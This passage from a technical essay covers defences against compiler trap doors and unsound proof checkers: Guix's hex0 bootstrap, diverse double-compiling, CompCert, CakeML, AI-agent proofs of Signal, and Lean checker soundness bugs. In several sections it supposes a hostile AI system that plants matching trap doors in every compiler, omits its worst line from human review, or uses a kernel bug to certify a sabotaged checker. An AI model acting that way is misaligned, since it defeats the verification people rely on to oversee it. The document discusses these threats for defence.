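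The developers of GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, have tried to do this. Like other distributions, Guix once started from a set of ready-made executables, about 250 megabytes in all, which the project described as "practically non-auditable". The developers cut this seed to half its original size, then to a quarter, and in 2023 they announced a version that starts from a 357-byte program. According to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, more than 22,000 packages are built from it.

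The program, called hex0, converts written hexadecimal digits into bytes. For a source line such as "58 # POP_EAX", hex0 ignores everything after the # sign and writes one byte with the hexadecimal value 58, which is the processor's instruction for taking a value off the stack. The source of hex0 is therefore a list of its own 357 bytes with explanations beside them. Two standard text utilities can turn that list into the executable, and so could a person with a device for entering bytes by hand. For this reason, Guix counts the seed as source code.

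Each program in the chain then builds a slightly more convenient one:

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Let the programmer refer to places in the code by label |
| M0 | Lets the programmer write names instead of numbers for instructions |
| cc_x86 | Compiles a small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | Compiles a larger part of C |
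| Mes | Interprets the language Scheme, in which its developers wrote a fuller C compiler |
| TinyCC | Compiles nearly all of C |
| GCC 2.95.3 | An old version of the full compiler, simple enough for TinyCC to build |
| GCC 4.9.4 | The starting point for the rest of the system |

The programmer Jeremiah Orians created stage0, the part from hex0 to M2-Planet. Mes is about 5,000 lines of simple C.

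The chain has to pass through old versions of GCC because newer ones need more software to build. Since version 4.8, released in 2013, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a much larger language than C. Since 2018, building the standard C library has required Python. The Guix developers found that much of their method had already been worked out by programmers in the early 1990s and since forgotten.

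In 2023, the build depended on more than the 357-byte seed. Guix ran the early steps with a ready-made copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, which at 25 megabytes was about 73,000 times the size of the seed. The whole build also ran on a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which nobody had built from the seed. A tampered kernel could have altered any file during the build.

A related project, live-bootstrap, starts without Linux. Its first program is builder-hex0, a minimal kernel written in hex0's notation. According to live-bootstrap, this kernel can run all of stage0. It then runs Mes and TinyCC, which build Fiwix, a small Unix-like kernel. The project's step-by-step description, *parts.rst*, explains that Fiwix runs the later steps until Linux replaces it. The README of stage0-posix, the version of stage0 that both projects use, says the kernel problem is now solved "up to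 the firmware level" and invites hardware developers to continue the work "down to transistors".

Developers were still improving this in 2026. In March, one explained in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that builder-hex0 can use no hardware except the display once it is running, so the whole build happens in memory and nobody can save a working system to disk until Linux starts. In April, another reported building all of stage0 on four types of processor, each with its own small kernel or firmware interface. Orians said in the same logs that someone had made a hardware version of hex0, and another participant noted that it has buttons for writing bytes and jumping to them. These are remarks in a developers' chat, and I would want someone outside the project to repeat the builds before relying on them.

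Instead of trusting executables, a reviewer of the chain has to read a lot of code. A reviewer who presented live-bootstrap at a 2025 hacker camp wrote on Hacker News that the first 19 steps, roughly stage0, run more than 700 executables, and that at least half could be removed. Another participant in the thread counted 181 steps in the document describing the path to Linux. The later steps include the source code of GCC, where a deliberate flaw would be far easier to hide than in 357 bytes.

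The code that Thompson's attack added to his compiler was six times the size of the entire hex0 seed, so the seed has no room for anything similar. But a tampered kernel, firmware or processor could still interfere, and so could a trap door in the source of any later step. A GCC built this way also makes a good second compiler for diverse double-compiling, which a tester can use to check the GCC that everyone else downloads. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* discusses Mes as a real-world application of the method.

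### When one author could have reached every compiler

Wheeler argues that diverse double-compiling favours the defender. An attacker has to tamper with every compiler the tester might choose, while the tester has to protect only the one they use, and can even choose it after the attack. This is convincing if the attacker has to break into one organisation after another, but much less so if the attacker is an AI system that programmers at all of those organisations use to write code.

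A perfect match requires the tampering in T to have exactly the same effect as the tampering in A, which is easy to arrange for an author who has tampered with both. Suppose A is the result of compiling s plus 99 hidden lines. T only has to recognise s and add the same 99 lines before translating it. B is then a faithful translation of s plus the hidden lines, so when B compiles s, it adds the lines again and produces A, byte for byte. The reasoning that guarantees a match between two untampered compilers also applies to two tampered ones that add the same hidden lines. Repeating the test with a third and a fourth compiler doesn't help if the same author tampered with those as well.

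So whether T could have carried this attack matters more than how different T is from A. An AI system that didn't exist in 1999 could not have tampered with a compiler from that year. A human attacker might have put a trap door in it, but that trap door wouldn't recognise a checker for Lean, a language that dates from 2013. Wheeler notes more generally that using a new compiler to check an old one gives less assurance than the reverse, because a new compiler can carry triggers for many old ones.

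The tester has to be sure that the old compiler is old. A file dated 1999 on a server may have been changed last month. Wheeler recommends using original discs that have been kept safe, or comparing copies from several separate owners. By the same reasoning, anyone worried about what AI systems have contributed since 2023 has reason to prefer a copy of the Guix chain stored that year to the version on today's servers.

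An old compiler could still be exploited. Wheeler mentions that someone who controls a new compiler's source could write it so that an old compiler's trap door affects it, but he considers this difficult because the author would have to know about the trap door. A more capable author could probably use ordinary bugs instead. TinyCC's mistake with 8-bit numbers did no harm, but an author who knew of such a mistake could write source code that looks correct to a reader but behaves differently when the old compiler compiles it. Using several old compilers with different bugs would make this harder, and having people write the source would make it harder still.

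People can also write T themselves. It can be slow and crude, because it only has to compile one program correctly, and Wheeler suggests that its owners could keep it secret until the test. An attacker would then have to plan for a compiler that nobody had yet written. The hidden lines would have to get in through something else, such as the operating system or the existing compiler that translates T for the first time. Starting from hex0 removes the need for that existing compiler.

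Both approaches are hard to apply to modern software. An old C compiler can't build today's GCC, let alone the Rust compiler that nanoda needs. John Hodge's mrustc, a Rust compiler written in C++, can build certain releases of the official one, but a tester must then build each later release in turn, up to the current one, and trust or read the source at each step. If an AI system contributed to the recent releases, the tester must again look for flaws in millions of lines of source.

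Developers can get around this by writing the proof checker in a language that old compilers already support. The Lean Kernel Arena has an entry written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and a plain C program would also work. Memory is more likely to be an obstacle than speed. Many old compilers produce 32-bit programs, which can normally use no more than four gigabytes, and a proof of 17 million lines may need more than that. The chain from hex0 has an advantage here because stage0 already runs on 64-bit processors.

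## Can the compiler itself be proved correct?

Diverse double-compiling and the chain from hex0 both aim to show that an executable matches its source code. Someone still has to read the source, which for GCC means millions of lines. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input specifies. If the proof holds, users have to read the statement of the theorem, which is much shorter, instead of the compiler. This is true even if the compiler's author was cleverer than they are and hostile to them.

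### What the theorem says

In this kind of theorem, a program's behaviour is what an outsider could observe, namely its inputs and outputs in order and whether it stops, crashes or runs for ever. A definition of the programming language in formal logic fixes which behaviours each program may have, and if there are several, the compiler picks one. For example, C doesn't fix which half of a sum a program works out first, so if f prints "a" and g prints "b", f() + g() may print "ab" or "ba".

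Let S be a source program and C the code that the compiler produces from it, and let X ⇓ B mean that program X can show behaviour B. The theorem, which computer scientists call semantic preservation, is

if S never runs into undefined behaviour, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

In words, the compiled program has only behaviours that its source allows. If someone has proved that the source code of a proof checker never prints "accepted" for an invalid proof, then the compiled checker never does so either. The source of login doesn't allow Thompson's extra password, so no compiler that satisfies the theorem could have added it. The theorem covers every source program, so nobody has to guess which ones an attacker targeted.

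The condition about undefined behaviour matters a great deal for C, because the C standard sets no limit on what a program may do after certain mistakes, such as writing to the eleventh place in a list that has room for ten. If a proof file makes a checker do that, the compiled checker can print "accepted" for an invalid proof, and the compiler's correctness theorem still holds. An attacker with a copy of the code would look for such a file. A verified compiler therefore helps most when someone has also proved the checker's source code free of these mistakes, or written it in a language that rules them out.

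The theorem also depends on the formal definitions of the two languages. If the definition of the source language differs from what programmers mean by their code, or the definition of the machine language differs from how the real machine behaves, the proof does not show that real programs are compiled correctly. The proof assistant that checked the proof must also be sound. Finally, the compiler that people run must be the one the theorem describes, which is the hardest condition to establish if one suspects the tools.

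### CompCert

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA have developed since 2005. It translates most of the C language into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. Leroy wrote its main part as mathematical functions in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and described it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009).

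At that time, CompCert translated a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and each pass had its own proof. For each pass, Leroy defined when a point in the original program's run corresponds to a point in the translated program's run. For example, the variable x might have to hold the same number as register 3. He then proved that whenever the original takes a step, the translation can take steps that bring the two back into correspondence, so the translation can reproduce the whole run. Because the translated program is deterministic, it can do nothing else, which gives the theorem in the direction stated above. Chained together, the 14 proofs cover the compiler.

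One pass of CompCert works like a strong prover paired with a weak checker, on a small scale. A processor has few registers, so the compiler must decide which variables can share one, and two variables in use at the same time can't. Finding a good assignment takes a clever search, which CompCert leaves to ordinary, unproved code. A short proved function then checks the result and stops the compilation if two variables clash. Bugs in the search can make CompCert slower or stop the compilation, but they can't make it produce wrong code.

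The 2009 version was 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years to write. By Leroy's count, 14 per cent was the compiler, 10 per cent defined the languages and 76 per cent was proof. So a sceptic could skip about 32,000 lines of proof and 5,900 lines of compiler, and read the 4,200 or so lines of definitions. The final theorem depends only on the definitions of C and the assembly language, so the sceptic could skip those of the intermediate languages too. In Leroy's tests, the compiled programs ran about 12 per cent slower than those from GCC at its usual optimisation level, which matters little for a checker that runs in minutes.

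The proof doesn't cover the first or last steps of compilation. In 2009 it left out the parser and the type-checker, which turn the text of a C program into a structure that the proved passes can work on. Jacques-Henri Jourdan, François Pottier and Leroy later added a proved parser, but the type-checker and the code that splits the text into words remain outside the proof. CompCert produces assembly language, and an ordinary assembler and linker, which the proof doesn't cover, turn that into the bytes that run. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't apply to a compiled checker that runs out of stack space on a very deep proof.

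### Six years of computer time

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah tested how much difference the proof makes. Their program Csmith generates random C programs and is designed to avoid undefined behaviour, so that each has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the executables. If one printed a different result from the others, its compiler probably had a bug.

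In three years the Utah team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major free compiler. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code errors came from an unproved part of its front end. After Leroy's group fixed them, the team spent about six years of processor time testing the development version, and it was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. They found bugs in the middle stages, where optimisation happens, of every compiler except CompCert.

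The proof didn't prevent one error. For functions that needed a lot of stack space, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was correct for the formal definition of the PowerPC processor, but that definition didn't limit the size of the number as the real processor does. The ordinary assembler rejected the instruction, which prevented any harm.

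A deliberate search would find no more bugs in the proved passes than Csmith's random one did, because the theorem holds for all programs. It would be much more effective than random testing on the type-checker, the assembler and the definition of the processor, so a capable attacker would start there.

### Who compiles the verified compiler?

Coq translates the proved functions into OCaml source code, and the OCaml compiler builds the CompCert executable from that code. The theorem is about the functions in Coq, so it would remain true even if the OCaml compiler carried Thompson's attack and added a trap door to the executable.

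The OCaml compiler is written in OCaml and comes with an executable of itself, which makes it a natural place for such an attack. In *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022), Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer checked OCaml 4.07 for one. They built it without the supplied executable, starting from a compiler, written in Scheme, for a small part of the language. They then applied Wheeler's test and got the same bytes, so that version's executable matched its source, provided their own starting tools were clean.

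*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to another proof assistant, Lean, in six weeks. Lean's kernel checks the ported proofs, so it hardly matters who wrote them, but it can't check that the agents copied the definitions of C and the processor faithfully. A reviewer can check that by comparing the definitions with the Coq originals. A subtler problem arises if someone uses the ported compiler to build a checker for Lean. Because the compiler's proof depends on Lean's kernel, a prover that knows of a soundness bug there could get a sabotaged compiler accepted as correct. With the Coq version, the prover would need a bug in Coq.

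### Compiling a compiler inside the logic

CakeML avoids the outside compiler almost completely. It is both a dialect of ML, the language family Milner used to write LCF, and a verified compiler for that dialect. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in *CakeML: A Verified Implementation of ML* (2014). They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition.

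The compiler begins as a function in HOL4's logic, compile, which takes a program and returns a string of bytes. The first theorem, called semantic preservation, is that for every program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves as p does.

So far, compile is a mathematical function, which a computer can't run directly. A tool therefore translates it into a CakeML program, c, and in the process proves the second theorem, that c computes compile.

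Next, HOL4 works out the value of compile(c). It does this by logical inference, in the way one can prove that 2 + 3 = 5 by applying the definition of addition repeatedly, only with vastly more steps. The result is a third theorem,

compile(c) = b,

where b is one particular string of bytes, the complete machine code of the compiler.

By the first theorem, b behaves as c does, and by the second, c computes compile. So b computes compile, and this is a theorem about the bytes of the executable. No earlier compiler produced b, whereas programmers would ordinarily build c with an existing ML compiler and trust it to translate c correctly.

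### How far this defeats the attack

Thompson's attack passes from one executable to the next, and b has no parent executable to inherit it from. Wheeler's test can establish something similar for an ordinary compiler, but the CakeML theorem goes further, because it also covers the source code. The function compile cannot contain a trap door, because the first theorem establishes that every compiled program behaves as its source does. Even if a far more capable author wrote compile, people would therefore have to read only the definitions of the CakeML language and the processor. They would have to read those closely, though, because someone who wrote one of them could add a clause that lets a program do anything once it encounters a certain 72-bit number, and the proofs would then permit the trap door.

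An attacker who can't tamper with the bytes could tamper with the proof assistant. HOL4 is an ML program, usually built with a compiler called Poly/ML. A tampered Poly/ML could detect HOL4 and make it accept a false theorem about b. Like LCF, HOL4 doesn't normally store a proof that a second program could recheck. But the third theorem records a calculation with only one right answer. Anyone could, in principle, apply Wheeler's test by running compile on c with a different ML system and comparing the bytes with b, without having to read the compiler's source.

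The first theorem also describes a model of the processor, and real chips may not match it. Anthony Fox and Myreen tested such a model of the ARM instruction set against real hardware. Their tests would expose ordinary misunderstandings of the instruction set, but would be unlikely to expose a chip that misbehaves on one secret input. A later version of CakeML runs on a processor that has its own correctness proof.

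The theorem also assumes that the bytes are in the right place in memory when the program starts and that nothing else interferes with them. CakeML writes b out as a list of bytes in an assembly file. An ordinary assembler and linker combine it with a short C file that lets the program read and write files. An ordinary C compiler, such as GCC, compiles the C file, and its output shares memory with the proved code. A tampered GCC could add instructions to that output that alter b after it has loaded. The program's correctness therefore still depends on an outside compiler, though the C file is short enough for a person to read along with its machine code.

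The theorem allows a CakeML program to stop early with an error if it runs out of memory. This is the safe way for a proof checker to fail, since it then accepts nothing. The larger restriction is that CakeML compiles only its own language, so it cannot compile nanoda, which is written in Rust. However, CakeML's developers have used it to build Candle, a proof checker with a soundness proof that extends to the machine code.

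### Proving one executable

One can prove that a single executable does what it should, instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. Then it doesn't matter which compiler produced the executable.

Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein did this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers had proved in 2009 that its C code meets its specification, but their proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. Using CompCert wouldn't by itself have extended the proof to the compiled code. The seL4 proof used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and a different formal definition of C, so the two theorems couldn't be combined directly.

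In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell and colleagues started from the executable produced by an unmodified GCC 4.5.1. One tool used the model of the ARM processor to turn its machine instructions into mathematical functions, and another put the C functions into the same form. Automatic solvers, programs that decide large logical formulas, then looked for any input on which a C function and its compiled version could differ. Comparing loops first required finding how the rounds of the two versions correspond, since an optimising compiler may unroll or rearrange them.

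At GCC's first optimisation level, the method covered all the functions in the original proof, which came from about 9,500 lines of C. At the second level, it covered most of them. Like the original proof, it left out the hand-written assembly routines and the code that controls devices. The solvers are also large programs, and no proof assistant's kernel rechecked their answers. Still, a trap door that GCC had added to one of the covered functions would have shown up as a difference, so the check did not depend on trusting GCC.

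Each new executable needs a new check, even if only the compiler's settings have changed. This was a serious drawback when proofs were hard to produce. In November 2026, Google DeepMind gave an idea of what happens when they are easy to produce.

### Signal's library, instruction by instruction

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that AlphaProof Code, DeepMind's system of AI agents, had proved the protocol's core protections down to the machine instructions. The work took four weeks. DeepMind, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), says nobody had previously verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this by any method.

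EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the most careful description of the paper's scope. The team linked libsignal, Signal's reference library, into a small command-line program that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. They compiled the program for AArch64 (64-bit Arm) and proved properties of the compiled file. The proofs cover the secrecy and authenticity of messages, including what an attacker who has temporarily broken into a device can learn about earlier and later messages. They don't cover key generation, and like nearly all proofs in cryptography, they rest on assumptions about the basic cryptographic operations.

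The agents first drafted definitions of the Arm instructions, of registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Humans and agents then worked out the security specifications. About 1.2 million lines of Lean covered the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million showed that the instructions in the file implement it. DeepMind's one-line summary of the project gives the figure as "over three million". Lean's kernel checked the result.

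About 26,000 lines, containing the security specifications and the definition of what the machine code means, had to be trusted without proof. Lean could check 250 lines for each of these, which is an excellent ratio, but agents wrote the first draft of the trusted lines too. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification. The agents then audited the proof and selected 1 per cent of the codebase for people to review again.

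Letting the agents pick is sensible if the worry is honest error, but not if the agents themselves are under suspicion, because they could leave out the worst line. A suspicious reviewer would use a simple program to list every definition that the final theorem uses, directly or indirectly, and then read them all. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind has raised a similar concern. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, he told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs and so set its own exam.

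The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. To test whether their specifications could be used to distinguish secure code from insecure code, they put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies, and in each case got a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is better evidence than finding no vulnerabilities, but both bugs were known beforehand, and a specification that catches them could still miss an unknown one. The researchers put most of their own effort into the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes their paper: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

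Other recent work verifies only the source code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) also delegates most of its proofs to AI agents and has Lean check them, but it states that its proofs assume the Rust compiler is correct, including the parts that produce code for each type of processor. A tampered Rust compiler could therefore produce a program that lacks the proved properties. A proof about the compiled file would rule this out, unless the compiler had also affected the program that checks the proof.

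Nanoda seems a good candidate for the same treatment as libsignal. A proof about its executable would take the Rust compiler out of the trusted computing base. A proof in Lean, though, would have the same problem as the ported CompCert. A prover could use a soundness bug in Lean once, to certify a nanoda that accepts false proofs, and never need the bug again, so a proof in HOL4 or Coq would be safer. DeepMind ran the Signal analysis as a research project and, according to Xataka, hasn't said what it cost, so it is hard to judge who else could afford such a proof.

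### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy of the University of Washington looked for bugs in three distributed systems that already had proofs. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers. The three were IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, and the academic systems Verdi and Chapar. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reported 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others lost data or gave clients wrong answers.

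None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although protocol bugs are common in mature systems without proofs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for instance, could lose data if a server crashed while replacing its saved copy. The proof had assumed that saving always works. Three bugs were in specifications. IronFleet was meant to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require it. The other two were in the verification tools, and one of these bugs let a tool report success after the underlying prover had crashed.

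The Washington team then wrote a testing tool aimed at the borders between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This suggests that anyone who knows where to look, including an attacker, can find many such bugs with little effort.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026. CE Labs, which makes the verified cryptographic library libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied the same day that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. Because Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, its count deserves some caution until others confirm it.

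The parts of a proof checker that correspond to Verdi's shim are the code that reads the export file, the library for large numbers and the few lines that print the verdict. These are short, and someone who has just proved the rules of inference correct might well not think to test them. The tool that misreported a crash is perhaps the most worrying of the 16 cases, because a prover could exploit a similar bug in a checker with a file that crashes it, without having to construct a false proof that looks valid.

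## How small and how well proved can a proof checker be?

A shorter proof checker gives an attacker less code to search for flaws and a person less to read. The shortest useful ones have a few hundred lines, while checkers for the most popular logics have thousands.

The sources for the counts below draw the checker's boundary in different places, so only the large differences mean much. John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, put its kernel at about 400 lines in a 2006 paper, and a Hacker News commenter recently put it at about 500. The counts for Lean come from MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Jared Davis and Magnus Myreen gave the count for Milawa, a theorem prover Davis built.

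| Checker | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| A Metamath verifier by Raph Levien | Python | about 350 |
| HOL Light's kernel | OCaml | 400 to 500 |
| Milawa's kernel | Lisp | 1,700 |
| A Lean checker, main file only | Rust | over 1,000 |
| The same checker with the modules it uses | Rust | over 5,000 |

Isabelle and Rocq are missing because it is hard to say where their kernels end. Isabelle's type of theorems depends on separate modules for types, names and theories, and Rocq's kernel includes an interpreter written in C. Both kernels are much larger than HOL Light's.

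### What a few hundred lines can do

Norman Megill's Metamath has essentially one rule. Each proof step names an earlier axiom or theorem, and the verifier replaces the variables in it with longer expressions. For example, putting C → C in place of B in the axiom A → (B → A) gives A → ((C → C) → A). The verifier compares the result with what the proof needs, symbol by symbol, and checks that variables required to stay distinct do so. A Metamath contributor on Hacker News reported checking more than 47,000 theorems in 6.35 seconds, and said that the project runs verifiers written by several people on every proposed change to its main library.

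The verifier is so short partly because the logic is in the proof file. Metamath has no built-in axioms, and even the rule that A and A → B together give B is a line in the file. Anyone relying on a Metamath proof therefore has to read the file's axioms and rules as well as the verifier. The verifier also treats definitions as axioms, so a prover could write a definition that contradicts an earlier one, and the verifier would accept whatever followed from the contradiction. To prevent this, the library's maintainers use a separate tool to check that each definition only introduces an abbreviation.

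In Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's successor to Metamath, the verifier itself distinguishes definitions from axioms. In his 2020 paper, Carneiro reported checking Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds. He also aimed to prove the verifier correct down to its machine code, so that people could use it to check the proof checkers of more complicated systems.

HOL Light follows the LCF design, in which only the kernel can create theorems. It has ten rules of inference, three axioms and two ways of introducing definitions. In one step, its kernel can compute only that a function applied to its own variable equals the function's body. Code outside the kernel derives everything else, including 2 + 2 = 4, by applying the ten rules repeatedly.

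Even a kernel this small depends on its programming language. Mark Adams, who wrote a similar checker called HOL Zero, pointed out that older versions of OCaml let a program change a piece of text in place. Code outside the kernel could therefore turn a finished theorem into a different one by renaming a symbol in it. Comparing the kernel's ten rules with a logic textbook would not reveal this flaw.

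Isabelle also follows LCF, but its kernel implements a general logic in which users set up other logics. Most users work in higher-order logic, which is built into HOL Light. Definitions have caused trouble in Isabelle too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle would accept a constant and a type defined in terms of each other, and that this led to a contradiction.

### What the kernels of Lean and Rocq have to do

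Lean and Rocq treat a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. If f has type A → B and a has type A, then f applied to a has type B, which corresponds to inferring B from "A implies B" and A. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement.

The comparison involves running programs, because both systems treat expressions that compute to the same value as identical. A proof of 4 = 4 is also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. No procedure can decide all such comparisons in Lean. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, gives an example in which, under a certain false assumption, an expression equals a fixed value exactly when a given Turing machine stops. Every Lean checker therefore misses some equalities. A checker may find that X equals Y and that Y equals Z, but not that X equals Z.

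By itself, a missed equality can only make the kernel reject a valid proof, but other code can be unsound if it assumes the comparison never misses one. The Lean Language Reference describes a soundness bug in a cache that chained earlier results, so that the result of one comparison depended on which others had come before it.

Inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members, account for much of the rest of the kernel. The natural numbers, for instance, consist of zero and the successor of any natural number. In HOL Light, code outside the kernel constructs an inductive type from an existing type and proves its induction principle, so a bug in that code can't produce a false theorem. In Lean and Rocq, the user declares the type and the kernel adds it, along with a rule for reasoning about its members.

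The kernel must therefore reject harmful declarations. Suppose someone declares a type Bad whose members are each built from a function that takes a member of Bad and returns a proof of False, the statement that has no proof. Given any member of Bad, one can apply the function inside it to the member itself and get a proof of False. This procedure is itself a function from Bad to False, so one can build a member of Bad from it. Applying the procedure to that member proves False, and every other statement follows from False. Kernels prevent this by rejecting any declaration that uses the new type as a function's input in this way. The public test bench for Lean checkers includes such declarations among its invalid files.

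Some declarations take more work. A user may define a tree as a node that holds a list of trees, which uses the existing list type inside the new type. The kernel handles this by making an auxiliary copy of the list type, according to a comment in Lean's source code quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's online discussions. One of the soundness bugs of July 2026 was in the code for such nested types.

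Lean's kernel has arithmetic built in for speed. By definition, the number one million is zero with the successor function applied a million times, and multiplying numbers in that form is too slow to be practical. The kernel instead stores numbers in binary and calculates with a fast library. This is sound only if the function named addition in the proof file really is addition, and a hostile prover may have written the file. Lean4lean, an external checker for Lean, compares those basic definitions with the expected ones, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. Another checker, *nanoda lib*, lets users switch the built-in arithmetic off, according to its documentation.

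Lean's history suggests that the extra features made soundness bugs more likely. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything except the kernel, which they extended with fast arithmetic, nested types and a quicker way of taking structures apart. Soundness bugs followed. Lean 4 also has many more users, who have had more chances to find bugs, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

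Rocq's kernel has similar duties and also supports a system of modules. For long calculations, it can use the OCaml compiler to translate an expression into machine code, then run that code. Whenever someone checks a proof that uses this option, the compiler is part of the trusted computing base.

### Paulson's complaint

In July 2026, Lawrence Paulson of the University of Cambridge, who created Isabelle, published *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. The post opens with Ramana Kumar's "proof" that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. Lean and nanoda had both accepted it because of bugs. Paulson wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another tomorrow.

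Paulson complains that the kernels of Lean and Rocq contain machinery that could be outside them. Isabelle and HOL Light users also work with inductive types and recursive functions, but code outside the kernel constructs them. He blames proof objects, which are proofs that the system stores in full. In a sentence quoted on Hacker News, he writes that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel."

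Storing proofs does give a kernel's designers a reason to include more in it. When a kernel can calculate, a proof can replace a long calculation with a single step. Georges Gonthier's 2005 Coq proof of the four-colour theorem relies on this. It includes a program that checks 633 map configurations and a proof that the program is correct, and the kernel then runs the program. Otherwise, the stored proof would have to list every step of the calculation. Several commenters added that Lean and Rocq users want their proofs to contain algorithms that a computer can execute, though one doubted that many people get their programs that way.

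Metamath weakens the case for large kernels. It stores every proof in full, and its verifier is shorter than HOL Light's kernel. A large kernel is needed only to keep stored proofs short while also allowing heavy calculation. Short proofs mattered a great deal when people wrote them by hand, but they matter less when the prover is an AI system that can write millions of lines in a few weeks. Anyone checking proofs from a prover they don't trust has good reason to ask for a longer proof in a simpler logic. It is unclear how much longer the Riemann proof would be without a kernel that calculates, and a file a thousand times the size would be hard even to store.

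### A second checker for Lean

Because Lean stores its proofs in full, a separately written program can recheck them from an export file. A message in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) describes a new format for this file that encodes text safely. The format is based on JSON, a common text format for data.

An external checker starts with nothing and works through the file in order. It checks each definition using only the entries before it. For a theorem, it confirms that the statement makes sense, then computes the type of the proof and tests whether it matches the statement. Chris Bailey's checker, Nanoda, also takes a list of permitted axioms from the user. By default it stops with an error if the file contains any other axiom, even one that no theorem uses. Bailey announced it in January 2024, along with a draft of a book on writing such checkers (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

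The export file contains some information that a checker could work out for itself. For example, it marks which types have a property that lets a checker skip certain proofs while calculating. A prover who edits the file can mark the wrong types, as in two of the invalid files in the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker that ignores those entries and recomputes them.

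Recomputing helps only if the second program does it correctly. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a declaration for which several versions of Lean's official kernel produced a faulty reasoning rule. When these versions checked the exported file, they computed the same faulty rule again, so everything matched. Running the same kernel twice, once inside Lean and once on an export, protects against tampering between the runs but not against the kernel's own mistakes.

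The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject. Speed breaks ties among those that can check Mathlib. In late November 2026, nano-lean was in first place, with no mistakes on 97 invalid and 150 valid files. It needed about a minute of processor time for Mathlib, against about 34 minutes for the official kernel. Lean4lean accepted no invalid files but rejected seven valid ones. That puts it well down the table, although rejecting a valid proof is a safer mistake than accepting an invalid one.

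Authors who start from someone else's code also copy its bugs. According to the Arena's description of lean4lean, Carneiro derived it from the official C++ kernel and it is "not really an independent implementation". Yet Lean's developers describe a false proof that was accepted by both the official kernel and nanoda, which was written separately. They believe lean4lean would reject it. Two programmers who work from the same description of the logic can overlook the same case, so it is worth testing how independent two checkers are instead of inferring it from who wrote them.

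In the same discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Joachim Breitner called the Arena a "nice safe walled garden" because it tests only whether a checker judges a given file correctly. Someone still has to produce that file from a Lean project and establish that its theorem is the one people asked for. Comparator handles these steps and, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*, can optionally run nanoda as a second kernel.

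### Checkers that come with a proof

A soundness proof for a checker has two parts. The first shows that the program accepts only statements that follow from the rules of the logic. The second shows that those rules lead only to true statements. The first part can stop at the checker's source code or extend to its machine code.

Milawa also shows how a small checker can grow without becoming less trustworthy. Davis started with a kernel that accepts only very detailed proofs, then wrote a second checker that takes larger steps. He used the kernel to prove that whenever the second checker accepts a statement, a detailed proof of it exists. The kernel then switched to the second checker, which Davis used to justify a third. The eleventh can rewrite formulas and carry out inductions in a single step. Nobody has to take the later checkers on trust, because each was justified by a proof that the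 one before it accepted, starting with the 1,700-line kernel.

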